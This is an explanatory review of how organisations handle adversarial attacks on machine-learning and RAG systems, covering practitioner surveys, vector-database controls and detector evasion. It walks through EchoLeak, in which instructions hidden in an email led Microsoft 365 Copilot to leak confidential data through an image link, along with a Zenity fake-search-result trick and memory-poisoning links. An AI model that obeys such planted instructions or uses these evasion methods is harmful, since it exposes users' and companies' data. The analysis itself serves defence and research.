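Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare, banking and cybersecurity. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security. All the organisations knew the standard methods for writing secure software, but only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction puts this at 25 of 28.)

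Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already protected models against attack. Some organisations that rented models expected the provider to protect them. Such assumptions are risky with encoders, since many teams use one that somebody else trained. The systems also gave analysts no view of what the models were doing. One analyst, more worried about phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

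In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people from European start-ups and had them draw their systems. The study examined participants' mental models of these threats, meaning the internal pictures people use to reason about how a system works and where it might fail. Nine of the 14 who gave their background had a PhD, and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. Even so, participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems, and might move from altered inputs to cryptographic keys within a sentence.

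Someone who thinks this way may believe that encryption and passwords deal with the problem, but an attacker can plant a document through a channel that is open to everyone. The participants were, however, more realistic than many researchers in thinking about whole workflows, whereas academic work tends to study a model in isolation. This wider view is useful for RAG systems, where an attack can enter when the software collects documents and do its damage several steps later.

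Experience seems to raise awareness somewhat. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) found low awareness of security and privacy in an online survey, but awareness was higher among people who had worked with machine learning for longer. It didn't depend on education level or field of work. Later papers give different sample sizes for the survey, either 83 or 72 people.

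Experience in security may matter more than experience in machine learning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals. Those who had studied or worked in security were more likely to worry about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The evidence is thin, because the sample is small and the results for security would not remain statistically significant after the usual correction for running six tests. The survey is also older than its publication date suggests, because the researchers recruited some participants at a conference in 2023.

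### Three barriers to defending a model

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why so few companies defend their models. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers with 1 to 14 years of experience, whom they recruited on a freelancing platform without mentioning security. Nearly half didn't know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. The researchers identified three barriers to defending models.

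Participants had little reason or opportunity to learn about attacks on models. They learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which hardly ever included such attacks. Company security training covered topics such as passwords and phishing, and several participants thought of security and machine learning as separate fields. Those who came across the subject usually found it through research papers, which they struggled to understand and apply, or through blogs and podcasts, which covered attacks more than defences. Three had encountered it at university, but none of them could describe a concrete defence. Only one participant had colleagues who specialised in the security of machine learning.

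The second barrier is that practitioners can't assess their own risk. Only one had tested a model for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and none monitored their models for attacks. They measured accuracy and tried unusual inputs, and one offered colleagues a treat for breaking the model. Some compared new data with last month's or waited for clients to report errors. These checks might reveal an attack that makes a model worse overall, but would probably miss one like Shafahi and colleagues', which hardly affected accuracy on other pictures.

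Some participants also misunderstood what an attacker needs. One worked for a company that let outsiders query its models over the internet, but believed that only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could create adversarial examples. In fact, an attacker can develop them by sending queries from outside.

The third barrier is the way companies organise and prioritise work. Data collectors often didn't know what the model builders did with the data, and the builders didn't know how it had been collected or checked. Security teams worked separately from both. A poisoned item enters during collection and causes errors after release, so perhaps nobody sees both stages. Participants also disagreed about who was responsible, variously naming security staff, web developers or the owner of the company. Defences had to compete with deadlines, budgets and accuracy, and some participants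 considered any loss of accuracy unacceptable. Many would have used a ready-made defence from a popular library, but none knew of one.

Of these barriers, the lack of monitoring most directly explains missed attacks, because a team that never looks for attacks will find them only by luck. Ignorance can lead a team to misread a warning sign, and separation between teams can stop the warning from reaching someone who would understand it. Tight budgets and worries about accuracy mainly explain why systems lack protection, but a team with no defences could still notice an attack in its logs.

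*Organization Matters* (2025) examines red teaming of generative AI, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before real attackers do. It reports that resistance and inertia within organisations limited which harms the testers identified and often sidelined the testers.

### Attacks that practitioners report

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four, or 17.3%, said yes. The researchers then sorted those respondents' descriptions of the incidents.

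| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Altered or manipulative inputs | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other attack not specific to machine learning | 4 |
| Missing or too vague to classify | 9 |

Only five of the 139 therefore described an attack on a model, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused them on purpose. In the clearest case, a poisoning attack, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the quoted descriptions mentions embeddings.

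Practitioners often found it hard to tell an attack from a fault. Six people who considered altered inputs a relevant problem did not regard them as a security issue. One suggested overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. Another reported that one very common family of malware had skewed a model's training, much as a poisoning attack would, but blamed a badly configured filter. That explanation may well have been right, but a team that always assumes a fault will retrain the model and move on, so a real attack would never appear in a survey. Reporting faults as attacks would make the count of attacks too high.

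In the survey of 139 people, the 40 who knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about specific attacks and had more protective measures in place, but they didn't report significantly more incidents than the others. They would be expected to report more if ignorance were the main reason for missed attacks. However, the groups were too small to rule out a real difference, and the protective measures might have prevented some attacks, which would hide any advantage in noticing them.

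In the survey by Kakkad and colleagues, 5 of 12 professionals said they had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. This figure isn't comparable with the 17.3%, because a vulnerability is a weakness an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has.

In a survey reported in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), practitioners rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack on their AI systems. The answers averaged about 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Random answers spread evenly over the scale would give the same figures. The researchers decided the answers contained too little information and left them out of the analysis.

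### How much access attackers really have

Practitioners who dismissed an attack often had a specific reason. Of the 139 people surveyed, 14 considered poisoning irrelevant because outsiders couldn't reach their training data, and eight doubted that anyone would want to try. One respondent's organisation trained its models on data from its own clinical studies, and a team like that could reasonably worry more about phishing than about poisoning.

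The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues provides some figures for this argument. Between April and July, 271 practitioners filled in at least part of a questionnaire about who could access their data and models. The table shows access for third parties, which excludes employees and clients. The remaining respondents gave another answer or none.

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not accessible |
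|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Submitting queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Seeing outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

An attacker who alters inputs with full knowledge of the model needs access to both its parameters and its inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents allowed this. The share rose to 34.6% when the attacker did not need the parameters. The researchers concluded that all six kinds of attack they examined are possible in practice, but that academic papers often assume the attacker has too much access. For example, most of the poisoning papers they examined assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Few respondents took 10% to 30% of their training data from public sources, and most took either less or much more.

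They found a similar mismatch in the number of queries. Eight of 11 papers on attacks without access to the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and about 24% of respondents allowed more. The attack on Amazon's Titan encoder needed roughly 18,000 queries per picture, which would still fit within the limits set by between 17% and 24% of respondents.

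Other answers in the same survey are more concerning. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, so someone could have tampered with those models before the respondents received them. Some teams kept their training data closed but had collected much of it from public sources, where an outsider could have altered it first.

Access also had no significant correlation with the respondents' knowledge of AI security. This suggests that many systems are closed for business reasons and not because someone weighed the risk of attack. A team might later open such a system without considering that risk. Some of the reasons for low concern were also wrong. In the survey of 139, five people who dismissed altered inputs as a threat cited the quality of their training data, which has little to do with whether altered inputs can fool a model.

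The argument about access is weaker for several attacks on embeddings. Shafahi and colleagues poisoned a single picture rather than 10% to 30% of the training data, and Zou and colleagues needed no access to the encoder. The risk to a RAG system depends on whether an outsider can add a document to the collection it searches, and the 2023 questionnaire has no question about this. A company could truthfully answer that its training data is closed while its chatbot searches a wiki that hundreds of people can edit. Grosse and colleagues caution that the real threat may be greater, since respondents could report only the routes they knew about.

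### Language models and unreported attacks

Most of these samples date from before RAG was in wide use. The 2023 survey excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research up to August 2025, found that most studies of practitioners still concerned traditional machine learning. It is unclear whether their findings about expertise and accountability apply to generative AI, where supply chains are more complex. Teams might now be better informed, or they might depend even more on models and documents they can't inspect.

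Research on newer systems has not filled the gap. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) examines methods for anticipating how someone might attack a system that uses generative AI. Little is known about whether practitioners accept these methods or how much effort they take to fit into everyday work.

Concern about attacks on language models is higher than it was in 2020. When OWASP updated its list of risks in August 2026, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text a language model reads. But a team that watches for hidden instructions could overlook a planted passage that merely states something false, or a harmless passage with a false vector.

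The small number of recorded incidents is hard to interpret, because people can't report attacks they didn't notice. A survey would find five incidents whether attackers hit five companies and all of them noticed, or hit 100 and only five noticed. Lakera, which sells AI security products, surveyed practitioners about the incidents they encounter in production for its *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), and its results have the same limitation. To estimate how many attacks go unnoticed, researchers would have to plant harmless test attacks in working systems or search old logs for attacks that nobody reported. Searching logs works only if the company kept them, and in 2020 Siva Kumar and colleagues were still urging developers to start recording the events that would reveal an attack.

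## Deployed systems: product controls, changed vectors and recorded incidents

An operator of a vector database can often see who used it and when, but the leading products don't check whether a stored vector is the one the encoder produced. Detectors and digital signatures can do part of this check. But most documented attacks on deployed AI assistants used ordinary planted text, which a signature on the vector wouldn't detect.

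### What vector databases check

For a paper dated May 2026, Wanger surveyed the documentation of seven widely used vector stores. "Partial" in the table means the feature exists but is off by default.

| Product | Access control | Encrypted connections | Access log | Integrity check, anomaly detection or provenance record for vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qdrant | yes | yes | partial | none |
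| Pinecone | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Weaviate | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Milvus | yes | yes | partial | none |
| Chroma | yes | yes | no | none |
| pgvector | from PostgreSQL | from PostgreSQL | from PostgreSQL | none |
| FAISS | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | none |

The last column combines three controls, and no product had any of them. An integrity check would detect changes to stored vectors. Anomaly detection would flag unusual vectors as they arrived. A provenance record would show which encoder had produced a vector and from what text. Without them, an access log may show that an account used the database at an odd hour, but not whether the vectors the account wrote match their texts. Tools that guard against data leaks don't help either, because they scan documents and network traffic, not lists of numbers.

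Wanger also designed the paper's proposed remedy, and so has an interest in showing that the gap exists. The survey covers only built-in features, so a careful operator may have added checks. Vendors may also have added some since May, so a buyer would need to check the current documentation. Still, a plausible cause of the gap is that companies first used these databases for product search and recommendations, where the vectors weren't confidential and nobody expected tampering.

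*向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial on vector database security, summarises the current entry on vector and embedding weaknesses in OWASP's risk list (2026). The risks include leaks between customers who share a database, recovery of a text from its vector, and planted content that distorts or blocks search results. OWASP advises operators to enforce each customer's access limits during the search rather than by deleting forbidden results afterwards.

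Eric tested this advice with three invented refund policies and a single question about the refund period. One customer had a genuine policy of 30 days, with a cosine similarity to the question of 0.716, and an unapproved document that said 180 days, with a similarity of 0.783. Another customer's policy said 365 days and had a similarity of 0.805. When the search compared the genuine policy with the other customer's, the other customer's ranked first, and a filter on customer identity fixed this. The filter did not stop the unapproved document from outranking the genuine policy, because both carried the right customer's label. The unapproved document only echoed the wording of the question, so the attack needed no optimisation against the encoder. The test illustrates the problem but does not measure how common it is.

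### Detecting changed vectors

Wanger's insider, who hides data in stored vectors, could evade both anomaly detectors with small rotations. This held for five encoders and, with one of them, across three collections, the largest of which had 16,763 passages. Rotating a batch of vectors together preserves the distances between them, and a small rotation also keeps each vector close to its original position.

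Someone who wants to steer a search must alter the ranking, not just hide data, but a small change may be enough. In the SQuAD tests by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, the median gap between the correct passage and its closest competitor was only 5° to 7°. Wanger's mildest noise turned vectors by about 15°, and the Isolation Forest detector caught 32% of these vectors at a 5% false-positive rate and 10% at a 1% rate. These figures are only a rough guide, because the noise was random and an attacker would turn a vector towards a chosen question. An attacker could also give one passage a copy of another's vector. Because the copy would be a normal vector, a detector that looks only for unusual ones would have no basis for flagging it.

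Routine checks of search quality may do little to reveal changed vectors. Wanger rephrased the content of 68 passages as 204 questions and found that the right passage came first for 82.8% of them, both with clean vectors and after small rotations. Noise that turned the vectors by about 29° lowered the share to 80.4%, a difference of five questions. An operator could easily attribute that drop to new documents or harder questions.

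The detectors failed completely against an attacker who knew them. One-Class SVM had an AUC of 1.000 against random noise of a certain size. When the attacker used the detector's scores to choose changes within the same limit, the AUC fell to 0.000, and the altered vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals. An AUC of 0 means that the detector scored every altered vector as more normal than every clean one. The operator could respond by flagging vectors that look too normal, but the attacker could then stop at an average score. Wanger didn't test whether these altered vectors can still carry hidden data, so the experiment demonstrates evasion but not a complete attack.

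### Signing each vector

VectorPin, Wanger's provenance check, works in three steps:

1. When the encoder produces a vector, the embedding service computes a hash of the vector and another of the source text. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character or number.
2. The service puts both hashes in a record with the encoder's name and the time, then signs the record with a private key.
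3. To check a stored item, a program confirms the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes from the stored text and vector, and compares them with the record.

If someone replaces the vector or edits the text, the corresponding hash no longer matches, and the program reports the two as different faults. This is useful because a changed text may only mean that a colleague updated a page without embedding it again, while a changed vector is harder to explain innocently.

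The signature check in step 3 proves that the record is genuine, but the program detects a changed vector only if it also recomputes the hash. Wanger suggests that an operator could check just the signature during searches and run the full comparison in regular audits. A changed vector could then mislead users until the next audit.

The comparison also requires an exact match. Some databases save space by storing compressed approximations of vectors. In Wanger's tests of two such settings, the returned vectors had average cosine similarities of only 0.76 and 0.88 to the originals, although nobody had tampered with them. Their hashes wouldn't match, so an operator would have to keep exact copies as well.

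In Wanger's main scenario, the attacker is an engineer who can write to the pipeline that processes new documents. Signing stops this engineer only if they can't access either the key or the signing service. An attacker can also copy a complete item, with its text, vector and signed record, into another collection. The copy will pass verification there unless the signed record specifies which collection the item belongs to.

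The most important limit of signing is that it doesn't detect malicious documents that the system embeds correctly. Suppose someone edits a company wiki to say that customers have 180 days to return a product. The encoder computes the correct vector for the false sentence, the service signs it, and every later check succeeds. The planted passages in PoisonedRAG would also pass. So would a cross-modal illusion, because the encoder itself produces the misleading vector from the altered picture. If an attacker has planted a backdoor in the encoder, a signature confirms only that the compromised encoder produced the vector.

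Wanger also recommends signing the source documents and the earlier processing steps. This would help an operator trace a false passage to the account that supplied it, but a passage signed by a trusted employee can still be false. For planted text, the operator also needs human review or one of the defences that inspect retrieved passages.

### Why most alarms would be false

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, as in the example of the company that takes in a million passages. A weaker detector makes this worse. Suppose users send 1,000,000 queries, 100 of which retrieve poisoned content. A detector with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate raises

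0.80 × 100 = 80 true alarms

0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false alarms

Only 80 of the 50,075 alarms, or about one in 626, are real attacks. The other 20 attacks would raise no alarm. An analyst who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 42 working weeks to review them all.

The next table changes one rate at a time.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
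|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80 | 49,995 | 1 in 626 |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 1 in 501 |
| 80% | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 1 in 126 |
| 80% | 0.008% | 80 | 80 | 1 in 2 |

Catching every attack would barely raise the chance that an alarm is real. Lowering the false-positive rate would help far more, but for half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless query in 12,500. Wanger reports no false-positive rate below 1%. The main experiment used 41 clean test vectors, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.4%.

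A second detector can help. If it had the same two rates and made its mistakes independently, both detectors would raise 64 of the same true alarms and about 2,500 of the same false ones, so about one shared alarm in 40 would be real. Real detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since an odd but harmless document may well trigger both. Grouping alarms by document could help more. If one planted page caused all 80 true alarms, it would stand out from harmless pages that each caused one or two, though popular harmless pages would also collect many.

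Given these numbers, a skilled analyst might miss an attack because closing alerts quickly is a reasonable habit after several hundred false alarms in a row.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of retrieval helping an attack on a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could follow them by putting confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

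The attack worked only if Copilot retrieved the email, and an email about one subject would be retrieved for few questions. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the researchers therefore wrote one long email with many sections. Each section had a heading on a different workplace topic, such as leave or staff induction, followed by the same instructions. A search system that cuts documents into passages would give each section its own embedding, so the email would be close to many possible questions. Copilot retrieved it for various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate and notes that Copilot may not have used a vector database.

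The researchers had considered an attack closer to the optimised ones tested in laboratories. With an older OpenAI encoder, they found that swapping or adding random characters could lower a text's cosine similarity with the original to 0.7, and they expected a language model to still understand the altered text. In principle, an attacker could use such variants to spread copies of one message across the embedding space. The researchers dropped the idea because they didn't know which encoder Copilot used and plain headings worked well enough.

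Microsoft's filter for malicious instructions missed the attack email because the text seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI. A reader might have wondered why every section repeated the same instructions, but the attack didn't require anyone to read the email. The email also told Copilot not to cite it. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

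Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both published details in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

### Other demonstrations and poisoned memories

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its *RAG Poisoning* entry covers malicious content that an attacker plants where a RAG system will index it, including content designed to appear for a particular question. The definition doesn't require the attacker to optimise the content against an encoder.

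Two of the associated cases date from August 2024. In one, the security company Zenity made Copilot give a user the wrong bank details while citing a reputable file. Zenity Labs describes how a victim could then send money to the attacker's account. In the other, the company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could extract private data from Slack's AI assistant. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces ATLAS entries, labels both cases as exercises. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) also describes research attacks on Copilot, which aim to corrupt its answers and expose confidential information.

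In the Zenity case, the attacker also hid planted material by putting a fake search result inside the text of an ordinary document, so that the language model treated it as a separate source. According to PromptRiskDB, this bypasses monitoring tools, and nobody can delete the fake result directly because it isn't a separate item in the collection.

Microsoft (2026) found companies using a related technique outside the laboratory on AI assistants that remember facts and preferences between conversations. The companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, they included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All the companies were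 legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

Microsoft counted attempts, not successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot. If an attempt succeeds, the false memory may influence an answer weeks later, as O'Flaherty explains in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026). By then, the user may have forgotten the button.

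These requests are easier to detect than an altered vector. A visitor can see the request by hovering over the link and can usually find the stored memory in the assistant's settings. Security teams can search email and click records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source", although different wording would evade the search. The technique isn't an embedding-space attack, because it doesn't depend on the position of the text's embedding, even if an assistant uses embeddings to look up its memories.

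None of these reports describes a criminal using content optimised against an encoder. The phishing pages in NIST's account came from criminals but involved no optimisation. Researchers have tried optimised content on commercial services, as in the test on Amazon's Titan. Criminals may have little reason to optimise their content while plain text works.

### Why few recorded incidents prove little

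For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with a collection of recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the collection had 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The votes counted for three quarters of each ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Vector and embedding weaknesses fell from eighth to ninth place, although the entry's scope didn't change.

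The ranking is a poor guide to how often these attacks happen, partly because OWASP took the incidents from public vulnerability databases, which mainly list software flaws. EchoLeak has an entry in such a database, although no customer is known to have been harmed by it. If a dishonest supplier edited a company's wiki to mislead its chatbot, the attack would probably never appear in these databases, because the software would have no flaw to list.

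Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but by incident counts alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard against prompt injection that few clean cases reach the databases. That is plausible for prompt injection, the best-known attack on language models, but it is a weaker explanation for changed vectors, because none of the products in Wanger's survey had a built-in check for them.

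Few incidents may be on record because victims don't notice the attacks, attackers prefer easier methods, or defences stop them. The short list therefore doesn't show whether embedding-space attacks are rare or many are going unnoticed. Microsoft's search suggests that the number of recorded incidents depends partly on whether anyone looks, because its team found the 50 requests by going through links in email traffic, not by waiting for victims to complain. The same search would have missed a document optimised to rank highly, which needn't contain any telltale words.

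Operators could get better evidence from their own systems by picking stored passages at random, recomputing their vectors with the same encoder and comparing the results with the stored vectors. If 10,000 passages all matched, the operator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 had a changed vector. In a collection of a million passages, almost 300 could still have changed vectors, and an attacker may need only one. To rule out even one, the operator would have to recompute every vector, and that still wouldn't catch a false document with a vector computed correctly from its text.
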